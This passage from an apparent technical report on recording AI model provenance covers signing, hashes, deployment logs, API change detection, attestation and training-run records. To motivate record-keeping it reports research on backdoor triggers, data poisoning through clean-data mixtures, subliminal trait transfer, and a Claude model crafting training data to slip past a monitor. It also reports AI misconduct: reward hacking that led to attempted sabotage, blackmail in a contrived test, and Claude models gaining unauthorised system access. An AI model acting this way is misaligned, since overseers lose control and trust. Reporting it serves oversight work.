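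A thief who copies the secret key can sign anything in the developer's name. Sigstore, an open-source signing project, avoids long-lived keys. As Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* explains, the signing program proves who is signing, either a developer with an ordinary login or an automated training job. Sigstore then issues a certificate that is tied to that identity and lasts just long enough to sign one model. The signature and certificate go into a transparency log, an append-only record of signing events. The developer stores the certificate and proof of the log entry with the model, so anyone can check the signature after the certificate has expired.

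The log also shows signatures that the company did not intend, such as when an employee secretly signs a model as the company, but somebody has to notice them. Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025) advises signers to watch the log for uses of their own identity. The software can also use a private Sigstore service, whose log outsiders may not be able to see.

### What a valid signature shows

A valid signature shows that the files are the ones the named party signed. It does not show whether the model is safe or how the developer made it. If a developer trains a hidden backdoor into a model and then signs it, verification will still succeed. CoSAI distinguishes claims about a model's hash from claims about the process and data that produced it, or about its score on a test. A developer can sign those other claims too, even if they are false.

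CoSAI goes too far when it suggests that signing makes producers immune to claims of negligence or liability. A signature could help a developer prove that a customer altered the model, but if the files were already faulty when signed, the signature would strengthen the evidence against the developer.

If an insider swapped the weights after training but before publication, a signature added at publication would cover the swapped version. CoSAI therefore recommends signing as early as possible and again on release. NVIDIA signs its models just before publishing them, so its signature is good evidence of what the company released but weaker evidence of what came out of training.

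### When the hash changes but the model barely does

A hash depends on the exact bytes in a file, and the same weight can be stored as different bytes. The number 0.5 is stored as four bytes (3F 00 00 00) in the usual 32-bit format and as two (38 00) in the 16-bit format. Converting a file from one format to the other changes the hash even if every weight keeps its exact value. Splitting a large file in two also changes the manifest. Quantisation alters the weights, usually with little effect on behaviour, but the new hash is as different from the old one as an unrelated model's hash would be.

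CoSAI says that a producer must sign each new version, including fine-tuned and quantised ones. A new signature alone would not show which earlier version the new one was made from. Suppose a regulator tested a model whose manifest has the hash 41d0, then found a model with the hash 9be7 on the company's servers. The regulator could not tell whether the second model was a compressed copy of the first or a different model. The change record therefore has to contain both hashes and describe the operation that produced the second model from the first. If it also identifies the conversion software and settings, the regulator can repeat the conversion and check whether the result has the hash 9be7, as long as the software gives the same output every time.

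A matching hash can also be misleading, because some serving software quantises weights as it loads them or applies an adapter from another file. The file on disk would still match its signed manifest, but the model in memory would behave differently. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (2026), which is about quantised models, calls this problem a "verifiability gap". To close it, the operator has to record the loading settings and the hashes of the base model and every adapter.

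Repeated hashing can be slow, since the largest models take up more than a terabyte. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) proposes hashing models on the graphics processors that run them. The method uses a Merkle tree, which hashes small pieces of the model, then groups of those hashes, and so on until a single hash remains. After a change to one piece, only that piece's hash and the few above it have to be recomputed. This should save a lot of computation after an edit to a few weights, but very little after quantisation, which changes almost every piece.

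### Who signs models

Adoption has been limited. According to NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*, the company has signed all the models it publishes in its NGC catalogue since March 2025, and customers can verify them with its public certificate. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) describes a prototype that automatically signs models when people upload them to Kaggle, Google's model-sharing site. IBM signs Granite models through Sigstore but still called the feature experimental in 2026. The software is also new. *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025) announced the first stable release in April 2025, but the project still labelled version 1.1.1 "alpha" that October.

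People can download all of these models. A customer who uses a model only through a company's programming interface (API) has no files to hash. Signatures on such a model would mainly help the company's staff and investigators with access to its systems.

### Which version answered which user

A deployment record links a model's hash to its use. It should state when each version started and stopped serving, what share of traffic it received, and which users or regions it reached. Developers often introduce a new version gradually, so two versions may be answering the same kinds of question at once.

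An operator cannot tell which version gave a particular answer from the share of traffic alone. Suppose the operator sends 10% of requests to a new version that has a certain fault in 6% of its answers, compared with 1% for the old version. Of 1,000 answers, the new version gives 100, six of them faulty, and the old version gives 900, nine of them faulty. A complaint about the fault is therefore more likely to concern the old version, even though the new one is six times as prone to it. To identify the version, the operator has to store its hash with each answer, or at least record the rule that assigned users to versions.

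The Claude Code complaints of early 2026 show how precise these records have to be. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* dates the three changes that caused the complaints. On 5 April, Opus 4.6 users had a lower default reasoning effort, which Anthropic had introduced on 4 March, and a bug was discarding the model's earlier reasoning in sessions that had been idle for over an hour. Anthropic had restored the higher default by 8 April, but the bug remained until 10 April. Neither problem was present on 12 April, but by 17 April there was a new one, a prompt instruction to be brief. An investigator would need to know the date of a complaint, the effort setting and how long the session had been idle.

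The record should also include internal experiments. Anthropic found that two unrelated experiments had made the bug hard to reproduce. One of them, a change to how the product displayed reasoning, suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions, so staff missed it even when they tested builds meant for the public.

Operators can make some of these records automatically. In 2024, after users complained that Claude 3 had got worse, Jason Clinton of Anthropic replied that tens of thousands of servers were all loading the same frozen file (quoted by Willison). If each server logs the hash of the file it loads, the company can support such a statement with evidence. Sigstore's *Trusting AI Models in Kubernetes* introduces a tool that validates signed models in Kubernetes, software that manages programs across many servers. An operator who saved the result of each check, with the time and the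 server's name, would have much of the information needed for a deployment record.

Even so, the same weights file can give worse answers on a faulty server. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) describes bugs that intermittently degraded Claude's answers in August and early September 2025. Anthropic ran the models on three hardware platforms, which made it harder to keep the service consistent. The record should therefore identify the serving software and hardware along with the weights.

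### Testing from outside

Customers rarely see deployment records, and a provider can replace the model behind an unchanged name, as DeepSeek did repeatedly with "deepseek-chat". Researchers have developed statistical tests that check a model's outputs for signs of such silent updates.

One of the most sensitive tests uses log probabilities, the logarithms of the model's next-token probabilities. Some APIs return the highest of them. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) sent models the single letter "x" and asked for one token in reply. The values vary slightly even when the model has not changed, partly because servers process several users' requests together, so the test compares averages. If a token's log probability averages −1.20 in one set of replies and −1.35 in another, the difference is 0.15. The test averages these differences over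 all the tokens returned. It then shuffles the replies into two random groups many times to see how often chance produces a difference as large.

In trials on small open models, this method could detect a single step of fine-tuning. Hourly checks would cost about 14 cents a year at GPT-4.1 prices, compared with $146 and $332 for two older methods. Adapters were harder to detect. In one small model, a step of LoRA training moved the weights about 3,000 times less than a step of full fine-tuning.

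The researchers also monitored 189 endpoints, each a particular model at a particular provider, for more than four months. They set a strict threshold of 12 standard deviations above the endpoint's recent average and still found 37 suspected changes. All but three affected open-weight models, whose users might have expected the weights to stay the same. When the researchers asked some providers about earlier suspected changes, Lambda and Nebius declined to give details, and xAI and Fireworks did not reply. Without the providers' records, nobody outside could tell whether the weights or the infrastructure had changed. The method also works only on endpoints that return log probabilities, which were 23% of those reachable on OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers.

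A later method needs only the text of the answers. At temperature zero, a model should always pick its top-rated token, so most prompts give the same first token every time. But for some prompts, two tokens are almost tied, and tiny rounding differences can determine which one the model picks. A small change to the weights tends to break the tie, so the model then picks the same token every time. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, looked for five such prompts per endpoint, recorded 50 answers to each, and later compared them with three new answers to each.

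Using several prompts makes false alarms less likely. If an unchanged model still picks two tokens equally often, three answers to one prompt will all match a quarter of the time. This will happen on all five prompts in only one of 1,024 checks on average.

The researchers checked 53 endpoints daily for 23 days and found eight lasting changes. The public changelog of Together AI, a hosting company, confirmed one of them. On 29 January 2026, the company had redirected requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to a different model, Ministral-3-14B-Instruct-2512. Customers who kept requesting the old name would have had to read the changelog to find out about the switch.

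These methods detect that something has changed. A customer may instead want to know whether a relay, a company that resells access to other companies' models, is supplying the model it advertises. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (Miao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a test based on how often different models give each answer when asked to make an arbitrary choice. The test uses five prompts that ask for a choice from a fixed set, such as letters, numbers or colours. It collects 50 answers to each prompt and compares the counts with 1,000 stored answers per prompt from a trusted source. The combined result depends most on the prompts with the strongest evidence, so one prompt can expose a substitute even if the other four do not.

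The researchers tried the test on 16 models, including GPT-6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, substituting each one for every other. For the four advertised models they examined most closely, the test was right more than 99.5% of the time, at a cost of 0.3 to 4.8 cents per audit. That average is a poor measure of false alarms, though, because only one case in 16 was an honest relay. A test that caught every substitute but wrongly flagged honest relays 5% of the time would still be right in 99.7% of cases. At that rate, an auditor who tested an honest relay every day would get about 18 false alarms a year.

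The same habits can help estimate how often a relay substitutes another model. Suppose the advertised model picks the number 7 in 60% of answers, a cheaper one picks it in 20%, and the relay's answers contain it 50% of the time. We would expect that rate if a quarter of the answers came from the cheaper model, since 0.75 × 60% + 0.25 × 20% = 50%. But with only 50 answers, the standard error on the estimated quarter would be about 18 percentage points, so a good estimate needs more answers or more prompts.

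Miao and colleagues stress that their test examines behaviour and does not verify the weights. An honest relay can fail because of a hidden system prompt, and a dishonest relay can pass by recognising the test prompts and sending only those to the advertised model. The trials also compared separately released models, so they give little indication of whether the test would detect a quantised copy. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) addresses that problem, using a 4-bit version of Gemma 2 as an example. The auditor needs a trusted copy of the original model to compare with the API. A copy is easy to get if the weights are open, but the developer would have to provide one for a closed model.

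None of these tests can be run retroactively. To find out whether a model changed last March, an investigator needs answers from the model that somebody collected before and after the suspected date. Developers could run the same lightweight tests on their own services every hour and keep the results, which would help reveal gaps in their deployment records.

### Attestation from the server

A server can also provide evidence of the weights it has loaded, using a secret key that the manufacturer built into its processor. When the machine starts, the hardware hashes the software that will run the model and records the result. That software hashes the weight files before loading them and adds their hash to the record. An auditor then sends a random number, and the processor signs it together with the hashes, so the server cannot reuse an old signed statement. The auditor checks the signature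 against the manufacturer's public key and looks for the weights' hash in the developer's signed manifest.

This works only if the software hashes the weights it actually uses, so the auditor has to know what the software does as well as recognise its hash. An attestation from one machine is also no evidence about the others, so a provider could show auditors a server running the declared weights and send customers to servers running different ones. To rule this out, the attested software would have to sign every answer or hold the key that encrypts the customer's connection. The operator would also have to save the attestations, because a server can attest only to what it is running now.

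Less complete measures are already in use. *Beyond Training* (2026) describes providers that sign a model's tool calls, which are its requests to run other software. The provider can later confirm which model made a call and that nobody has altered it, but outsiders cannot. Attestation on protected hardware relies on confidential computing, and CoSAI listed combining this technology with model signing as a subject for future research.

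Cryptographers have also developed ways to prove mathematically that an answer came from particular weights, without trusting the hardware. In their log-probability study, Chauvin and colleagues note that one such system, zkLLM, takes several minutes to produce a proof for a model with 13 billion weights. That is far too slow for a chatbot's everyday traffic, though a regulator might accept the delay for an occasional spot check.

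## Recording fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

A matching hash identifies the weights a server loaded. To find out how those weights were changed from the previous version, an investigator needs the change record for the training run that produced them. A good record would include the developer's reason for the run and enough detail for a competent engineer unfamiliar with it to set up the same run again.

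### What the record has to hold

For any fine-tuning run, the developer should record:

- the hash of the parent model and the hash of the resulting weights
- the exact version of every dataset, and the order in which the model saw the examples
- the commit (the exact saved version) of the training code
- the settings, such as how far each step moves the weights
- the random seeds
- the hardware and software libraries
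- the scores of the parent and the new model on the same tests
- who approved the run, when and why

The order of the training data is worth recording because it affects the weights. Take a model with a single weight that starts at 0 and moves halfway towards each training example. If the model is trained on 2 and then 4, the weight goes to 1 and then to 2.5. With the same examples in reverse order, the weight goes to 2 and stays there.

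Training software usually shuffles the examples with a random seed, and the same seed should reproduce the order unless an update to the shuffling code changes the result. Saving the order itself is therefore safer. At four bytes per entry, the order of 12,000 examples takes up 48 kilobytes.

### Why a dataset's name is not enough

The fields about data are the most demanding, and several experiments show why developers need them. The insecure-code experiment by Betley and his co-authors, described earlier, has since appeared in *Nature* as *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026). According to *人工知能* (2026), Nature Asia's Japanese summary of the study, GPT-4o rarely wrote insecure code before fine-tuning and did so more than 80% of the time afterwards. Its rate of misaligned answers to the unrelated questions rose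 from 0% to about a fifth. A developer who tested only coding would have found the first change and missed the second. The tests in a change record should therefore cover subjects well outside the training data.

Tests of a fine-tuned model should also use the prompts from its training data. In one experiment in *Emergent Misalignment*, researchers trained models to write insecure code only when a trigger appeared in the prompt. The models became misaligned only when the trigger was present, so someone who did not know the trigger would have seen nothing wrong. A dataset saved without its system prompts could omit the text that sets off the behaviour.

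Fine-tuning data can cause broad misalignment even if nobody wrote it maliciously. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) describes two datasets of human-written chemistry posts from Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site. Both had this effect, and it was stronger for the most downvoted posts. A developer who selects posts by their votes should therefore record the selection rule as well as the source.

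A small adapter needs as full a record as a large fine-tune. Turner, Soligo and colleagues induced broad misalignment with a single rank-1 LoRA adapter, the smallest kind. For a 4,096 by 4,096 grid of weights, the developer of such an adapter trains 8,192 numbers instead of 16.8 million. These form two lists of 4,096 numbers, which multiply together to give a correction for every weight in the grid.

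In distillation, a teacher model can pass traits to a student through seemingly unrelated data, a phenomenon called subliminal learning. In one experiment, a teacher that prefers owls generates lists of numbers, and a student trained on them comes to prefer owls too. Anthropic reports that AI classifiers could not reliably detect such traits in the data, and that researchers who read many examples found no sign of them. The transfer depended on the two models having the same base. Data from a teacher based on GPT-4.1 nano passed on traits to a student based on GPT-4.1 nano, but not to one based on Qwen2.5. Inspecting the data may not reveal the transfer, but if the record names the exact model that generated the data, an investigator can at least check whether teacher and student share a base.

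A shared base is not always necessary, though. Google DeepMind's *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?* investigates where two habits of a Gemini model came from. The model sometimes doubted that the year was 2026, and it resorted to blackmail in a highly contrived test. The researchers took 10,000 prompts from Olmo 3's fine-tuning data and trained the base model of Gemini 3 Flash on answers from various models. Both habits appeared when Gemini 3.1 Pro had written the answers, even though Pro and Flash have different starting points. Neither appeared when the answers came from Olmo's own dataset, where two other models had written them.

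The team then switched which model's answers were used for small groups of prompts. For 734 of the 10,000 prompts, one of the answers mentioned a date. Using Gemini's answers for only those prompts caused the date confusion, and using Olmo's for only those prompts prevented it. Switching the answers to a group of 540 role-play prompts had the same effect on blackmail. Yet deleting either group from the Gemini data made almost no difference, apparently because the model learned similar behaviour from the remaining answers. Rosser and Lee, in *data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, likewise found that removing the examples that seemed responsible often had very little effect on Olmo models.

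The developer should label every example with the hash of the model that wrote it, or with the model's dated name if the hash is not available. These results count against the common practice of only describing a dataset as "synthetic" or listing the models that contributed to it, because the two habits depended on which model had answered about 5% to 7% of the prompts.

### Why screening each dataset is not enough either

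Developers commonly screen training data for harmful content, and might record that it "passed safety screening". *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues, 2026) tested how reliable such a result is. The researchers had a Claude model write training data meant to misalign a small research model without alerting a monitor similar to those Anthropic uses in production. Given enough attempts, Claude succeeded, mostly by hiding the behaviour in fiction and role-play. The test deliberately favoured Claude, which could practise against the monitor, and most developers' data is not written to evade one. Still, the reliability of a pass depends on the monitor, so the record should identify the monitor's version, and the developer should keep the data for rescreening with a better one.

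A dataset that is harmless by itself can also become harmful when combined with another. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) told a teacher model to always answer in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German, and a student model trained on them alone never answered in German. The researchers then added 100,000 lists that the same teacher had written for other users without the German instruction. A student trained on the combined lists answered in German to 72.0% of prompts that mentioned Michael and to none of the others.

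Longer training did not explain the second student's result. Training on the 5,000 lists for as many steps as on the largest mixture still produced no German, and using twenty times as many of Michael's lists, without the clean ones, produced German at a rate of at most 4.0%. Removing the names from the prompts reduced the rate to zero.

The likely explanation is that the clean lists told the student what to associate with German. When every request for numbers comes from Michael, the student can link German either to number tasks or to the name. It tends to choose the task, which is the more prominent feature, so the effect does not show up in ordinary conversation. The clean lists are number tasks without any link to German, so they leave the name as the only candidate. Clarke and colleagues express this in a simple formula:

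L = 1 / (1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q·n_c))

L is the share of the teacher's trait that the student shows when the name appears. There are n_p poisoned examples and n_c clean ones. The value q measures how closely the clean data is related to the poisoned task, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (the same task). The constants a and c represent the student's tendency to keep its original behaviour. This tendency works like adding imaginary examples that don't show the trait, where a is the number with the task alone and c is the number with the name alone.

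With the paper's constants, a = 50 and c = 1,500, the 5,000 poisoned lists alone give L = 1/(1 + 0.3 + 30), or about 3%. Adding 100,000 matching clean lists shrinks the last term from 30 to 0.015, and L rises to 76%. The researchers picked the constants for illustration, so the fact that 76% is close to the observed 72% is not independent evidence for the formula. The formula also does not account for one of their results, in which Google's small Gemma 3 model learned the German habit from about 50,000 poisoned lists without any clean data.

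The effect extends to misbehaviour. The team trained Qwen3-8B on 970 examples, some or all of which showed an assistant gaming its grading criteria under a prompt that asked it to do so. When all the examples were of this kind, 6.7% of the model's answers under that prompt were misaligned, against 4.3% for the untrained model. When 20% were of this kind and the rest were the model's own ordinary answers, the rate rose to 15.7%. When maths word problems replaced the ordinary answers, it was 6.0%. Under a normal assistant prompt, the model trained on the mixture with its own answers was misaligned 4.5% of the time, so routine tests would probably have missed the problem.

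Most of these experiments used adapters on two small models and data that the researchers had built for the purpose. Other studies have found that clean data weakens a poison or has no effect on it, and the effect in a given run is hard to predict. That uncertainty is reason enough to record the whole mixture with its proportions, including the data that nobody suspects. Approvals should also apply to a particular mixture, so a developer should not carry a dataset's approval over from one run to the next, where the other data may be different.

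The settings should be recorded with the same care. One word in a settings file specifies the optimiser, the rule that turns each step's errors into changes to the weights. When Clarke and colleagues replaced AdamW, a common optimiser, with a simpler one, the adapter-trained student never answered Michael in German.

### What reinforcement learning adds

A model in reinforcement learning trains on its own answers, so a record of the input files leaves out most of what the model learned from. The developer also has to record the tasks, every reward model with its hash and weighting, the code that grades answers, and each answer with its separate scores.

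A reward model is itself a trained model, so it needs its own change record. If the developer uses another company's model as a judge through an API, the developer cannot hash the judge's weights and can save only its dated name, the prompt and every score it returned. A later investigator could read those scores but might never be able to use the same judge to score a new answer.

Grading code is easy to neglect because it looks like routine infrastructure. If a script awards a point whenever a program finishes without an error, a model can earn the point by writing a program that exits immediately. Training will then reinforce that trick, along with whatever else the model was thinking about when it found it. Owain Evans, one of the researchers behind the insecure-code study, told 80,000 Hours about a model trained by Anthropic in which learning to cheat on coding tasks led to broader misalignment.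 He said the model attempted sabotage when Anthropic used it on a real codebase for safety research. To find the origin of such behaviour, an investigator would need the flawed grading script as it stood during the run, because engineers will probably have fixed it by then.

Keeping only a small sample of the model's answers saves space but loses most examples of rare behaviour. A run with 1,000 steps, 256 tasks per step and eight answers per task produces about two million answers. If one answer in 10,000 shows alarming behaviour, the full set contains about 205 cases. A random 1% sample would contain about two, which is too few to show when the behaviour began or which reward encouraged it.

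Full transcripts helped Anthropic find security incidents in 2026. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems during security tests. A search of roughly 141,000 transcripts found three of them. The fourth was in a group of transcripts which that search had missed and which staff came across in August while collecting material for METR. The company then searched about 481 million stored transcripts, including many from reinforcement learning. An automatic scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found no other case as serious.

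Claude's instructions in those tests described a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had given Claude access to the real internet. A record of the intended set-up would have wrongly listed no internet access. For each task environment, the developer should log which tools and networks the model could actually reach.

### Borrowing the form from software

Software companies face a similar problem when they turn source code into a program. Users cannot easily tell what went into the program, so the build system writes a provenance statement. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) is an industry specification for such statements. It uses the format of in-toto, a general standard for signed claims about files. An in-toto statement has a subject, which identifies the files by their hashes, and a predicate, which contains the claims about them.

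In 2023, Google proposed that developers treat a training run as a build and its data as a dependency. The comparison works well, and most fields in SLSA's provenance format have an obvious use in training.

| SLSA field | Meaning for software | Use for a training run |
|---|---|---|
| subject | The finished program | Hashes of the new weights or adapter |
| buildType | The kind of build and how to run it | The training method, such as LoRA fine-tuning |
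| externalParameters | Inputs the user chose | Settings, seeds and the choice of data |
| internalParameters | Inputs the platform set | Number and type of chips, numerical precision |
| resolvedDependencies | Files the build used | Parent model, datasets, code, reward models |
| builder | The platform that ran the build | The training cluster and its software versions |
| metadata | Run number, start and finish times | The same |
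| byproducts | Other files useful for debugging | Logs, checkpoints and sampled answers |

SLSA's list of dependencies is explicitly unordered, so the order of the data needs its own field. Internal parameters are optional, but a training record should include them because, according to the specification, they may be necessary to reproduce a build. The experiments above suggest that machine learning needs some special extensions to SLSA, although Google said in 2023 that it needed none, while conceding that SLSA needed more work on describing datasets and pretrained models. SLSA allows organisations to add their own fields, which a developer could use to record the order of the data, the model that wrote each example and the weighting of each reward.

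SLSA's *Build* track grades how hard it is to falsify a statement:

- Level 0 has no requirements.
- At level 1 the provenance exists, but it may be incomplete or unsigned. This catches honest mistakes, such as training on last month's dataset, but anyone can forge it.
- At level 2 a hosted platform generates and signs the provenance, so tampering afterwards invalidates the signature.
- At level 3 the platform also keeps runs from influencing one another and keeps the signing key out of reach of the steps that users define. An engineer's training script could not sign a statement that it had used version 14 of a dataset after loading version 15.

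Level 3 would be a sensible target for models in public use, but it does not guarantee a complete record. Even at that level, SLSA requires only a best effort at listing dependencies, so the provenance might omit an extra file that a script downloads during training. The developer can close most of this gap by blocking network access during training or logging every download. The level also applies to only one step, so a level 3 adapter can be built on a base model of unknown origin. SLSA does not address producers who set out to deceive, since they control the platform.

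Existing platforms may not suit large models. In 2023 Google could recommend ready-made SLSA services only for training that did not need specialised AI chips, so a developer with its own cluster would have to build the controls into it. A separate SLSA track planned for the build environment would add a check of the machine against known good values when it starts. This would strengthen the evidence about hardware, which otherwise comes from the platform itself.

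### A record for one adapter

In the invented example below, a bank fine-tunes a supplier's model to answer questions about mortgages. The hashes are again shortened to four characters.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| subject | mortgage-adapter-7, hash 6d2f |
| buildType | LoRA fine-tuning on examples, template 3 |
| externalParameters | Rank 8, AdamW, learning rate 0.0001, 16 examples per step, 3 passes through the data, seed 1234 |
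| internalParameters | 8 chips of one named type, 16-bit precision, deterministic mode off |
| resolvedDependencies | Base model 91be; tokenizer e09d; dataset version 14, hash 3c70; training code commit a41c; software image 58fa |
| bank_dataOrder | List of example numbers in the order used, hash b25d |
| bank_dataAuthors | 9,000 answers by mortgage advisers, 3,000 by model c8e3; label on every example |
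| builder | The bank's training cluster, level 3 |
| metadata | Run 2291, 3 March 2026, 09:12 to 11:40 UTC |
| byproducts | Training log; checkpoints at steps 750 and 1,500 |

A reader can easily cross-check the numbers. With 12,000 examples and 16 per step, each pass takes 750 steps, so the checkpoints fall at the end of the first and second passes and the finished adapter comes after step 2,250.

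The platform can sign all of this as soon as training ends, before anyone has tested or approved the adapter. Two further in-toto statements about the same hash can cover those steps. The evaluation team might sign one reporting that, on 500 test questions, the adapter raised the base model's correct answers from 71% to 88% but lowered the share of unsuitable loans that the model advised against from 96% to 91%. The head of mortgage lending might sign the other: "Approved for a two-week pilot to fix wrong answers about early repayment fees. Fall in suitability score accepted because advisers will review every recommendation."

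If a customer later complains about an unsuitable loan, the investigator can see that the bank knew of the weakness and relied on human review to contain it. The investigator would then need to find out whether the pilot ended after two weeks and whether the advisers reviewed the recommendations.

### Bills of materials and content credentials

Many companies already use a software bill of materials, a list of the components in a product. The two main formats, CycloneDX and SPDX, now cover AI models. CycloneDX 1.6 can embed a model card with the model's task, architecture, datasets, test results and limitations. It also has fields for a component's ancestors. SPDX 3.0 has one profile for AI, which includes training settings, metrics and known limitations, and another for datasets. It can also record that a model was trained on a particular dataset.

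The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) is better known for signed labels that show how an image was made, but its *Guidance for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* extends the labels to models. A fine-tuned model and a LoRA adapter each have two "ingredients", the base model and the fine-tuning dataset. When someone uses an adapter, the label on the output can describe the adapter either as a fine-tuned model or as one of two models working together. The second option is clearer to readers who do not know that an adapter does not work without its base model, but C2PA has not yet settled how to describe such combinations.

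| Item | CycloneDX 1.6 | SPDX 3.0 | C2PA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parent model | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Datasets | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Test results | Yes | Yes | Only through a linked model card |
| Training settings | No dedicated field | Yes | Left to future guidance |
| Order of the data | No dedicated field | No dedicated field | Names the risk, but has no dedicated field |
| Model that wrote each example | No dedicated field | No dedicated field | No dedicated field |
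| Reward models and grading code | No dedicated field | No dedicated field | No dedicated field |
| Reason for approval | No dedicated field | No dedicated field | No dedicated field |

A determined developer could record most of the missing items in free text or custom fields. CycloneDX can also describe the workflow that produced a component, and SPDX has a build profile similar to SLSA's. But if every company uses its own wording, an investigator cannot search all their records the same way, and a blank custom field does not look like an omission.

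Of the three, only C2PA explicitly warns that an attacker could poison a model by tampering with the order of its training data, but oddly its guidance provides no field for recording that order. The guidance can also help protect the other formats. It points out that files in the older SPDX 2.3 format are unsigned, so an attacker could change the hashes in them, and suggests signing them with C2PA's tools.

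SLSA is the best starting point for recording training runs because it describes the training process, while a bill of materials mainly describes the resulting model. The bank could generate its bill of materials from the SLSA record, but not the other way around.

### Why the recipe cannot replace the checkpoints

A record this detailed is still not a reliable substitute for keeping the intermediate weights. Rerunning the job will often produce different weights, even with the same data, code and seeds.

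The main reason is rounding. Suppose a computer keeps only three significant digits and adds 1.00, 0.004 and 0.004 from left to right. It rounds 1.004 down to 1.00 twice and ends with 1.00. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.008, and the total rounds up to 1.01. AI chips keep more digits but have the same problem. They split large sums among thousands of parallel workers, and some routines add the partial results in whatever order they arrive. Using a different number of chips or a new version of a software library can also change the order.

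Each difference is tiny, but the next training step starts from different weights, and the gap can grow over thousands of steps. The problem is worse in reinforcement learning, because rounding can change which of two almost-tied tokens the model picks. The model then writes a different answer, receives a different score and trains on different data from that point on.

Developers can make training deterministic, so that the same job on the same machines gives identical weights. This requires routines that add numbers in a fixed order, which are often slower. The slowdown depends on the model and the hardware. If it were 30%, training the larger Olmo 3 model would take 73 days instead of 56, with the same chips occupied throughout. The developer would also have to keep the old software, and chips of the same type in the same arrangement, for as long as anyone might want a rerun. That is feasible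 for the bank's two-and-a-half-hour job, where deterministic mode would be a worthwhile precaution that adds little time. For a frontier model, it would take a lot of extra computing and upkeep to get something a saved file provides directly.

An approximate rerun may not be enough for an investigation. When Clarke and colleagues repeated their experiments on mixtures of clean and poisoned data, the same rise and fall appeared each time, but the height and position of the peak varied. Their fully fine-tuned Gemma models give a stronger reason to keep checkpoints. These models learned to answer Michael in German, but in most runs the behavior disappeared in later passes through the data. An investigator with only the final weights from those runs would see no sign of it, and a rerun might not reproduce it at the same point.

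SLSA's rule for byproducts was written for software, but it also fits model training. It recommends keeping only the intermediate files that are likely to be useful later and hard to reproduce. Training checkpoints meet both conditions. C2PA goes further and recommends giving each checkpoint its own credential, with the previous checkpoint and the training data listed as ingredients. It accepts a credential for the final model alone if the developer will not base a release on the earlier checkpoints. That may be enough for tracing versions, but an investigator may need a checkpoint precisely because it never led to a release.

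To restart training from a checkpoint, the developer has to save the weights, the optimizer's state (for AdamW, two running averages for every weight), the position in the training data, and the state of the random number generator. If the developer saves only the weights, an investigator can still test how the model behaved at that moment, but a restarted run will drift from the original sooner than it would with the full set. The full set takes several times as much space as the weights, so a developer might keep it for a few checkpoints, such as those at the start of each training stage, and save only the weights for the others.

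## Recording edits, deletions, merges and conversions

A developer can edit a fact in a model, merge two models or quantise one without a training run, on a single machine and often within minutes. Some kinds of unlearning need only brief fine-tuning. Record-keeping software attached to the training cluster may miss all of these changes. Endal, Vcric and colleagues (2025) point out in *Modifying AI Under the EU AI Act* that legal thresholds based on computing power may miss them too. However, merges and conversions are much easier to repeat than training, so an investigator who has the input weights and settings can usually check the recorded result by repeating the operation.

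### Editing a fact

A language model processes text through a stack of layers, each with its own grids of weights, called matrices. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) studied which parts of a model matter when it completes a sentence such as "The Space Needle is in downtown". They scrambled the model's internal representation of the subject so that it would probably no longer answer "Seattle", then restored single activations to see which ones brought the answer back. Across 1,000 statements, restoring middle-layer activations at the last token of the subject's name had a strong effect.

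Their editing method, ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), treats one matrix in those layers as a lookup table. The input, or key, represents the subject, and the output, or value, represents what the model recalls about it. ROME calculates the key by averaging activations over a set of short texts that end with the subject's name. It then searches for a value that makes the model give the new answer without changing its idea of what kind of thing the subject is. Finally, it changes the matrix so that the key produces the new value:

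W′ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k)ᵀ, where Λ = (v − Wk) / ((C⁻¹k)ᵀk)

W is the old matrix, W′ the new one, k the key and v the new value, so v − Wk is the difference between the developer's desired output and the current one. C summarises the keys that ordinary text produces, and Meng and colleagues estimated C from a sample of Wikipedia. Using the inverse of C reduces the change's effect on patterns that are common in such text.

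The two-weight spam filter is small enough to edit by hand. Its weights are 0.8 for each exclamation mark and −1.5 for each earlier message from the sender. It blocks a message with three exclamation marks from someone who has written once before, with a score of 0.9. Suppose the developer wants this message to score −0.3 instead. The key k is (3, 1) and the gap is −0.3 − 0.9 = −1.2. Suppose also that C comes from four ordinary messages, of which three have one exclamation mark each and come from strangers, and one has none and comes from someone who has written once before. C then has 3 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so C⁻¹k is (3/3, 1/1) = (1, 1), and Λ is −1.2/(3 + 1) = −0.3. Both weights fall by 0.3, to 0.5 and −1.8, and the message now scores 0.5 × 3 − 1.8 = −0.3.

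The edit also unintentionally affects other messages. A message from the same sender with two exclamation marks used to score 0.1 and go to spam, but it now scores −0.8 and reaches the inbox.

In a large model, W might have 4,096 rows and 16,384 columns. A ROME edit changes nearly all of its 67 million weights, but two lists totaling 20,480 numbers describe the change, as with a rank-1 adapter. A developer should save those lists, which take up about 80 kilobytes. Subtracting their outer product from W removes the edit, apart from rounding. Any later edits may then need retesting, because ROME calculated them with the first edit in place.

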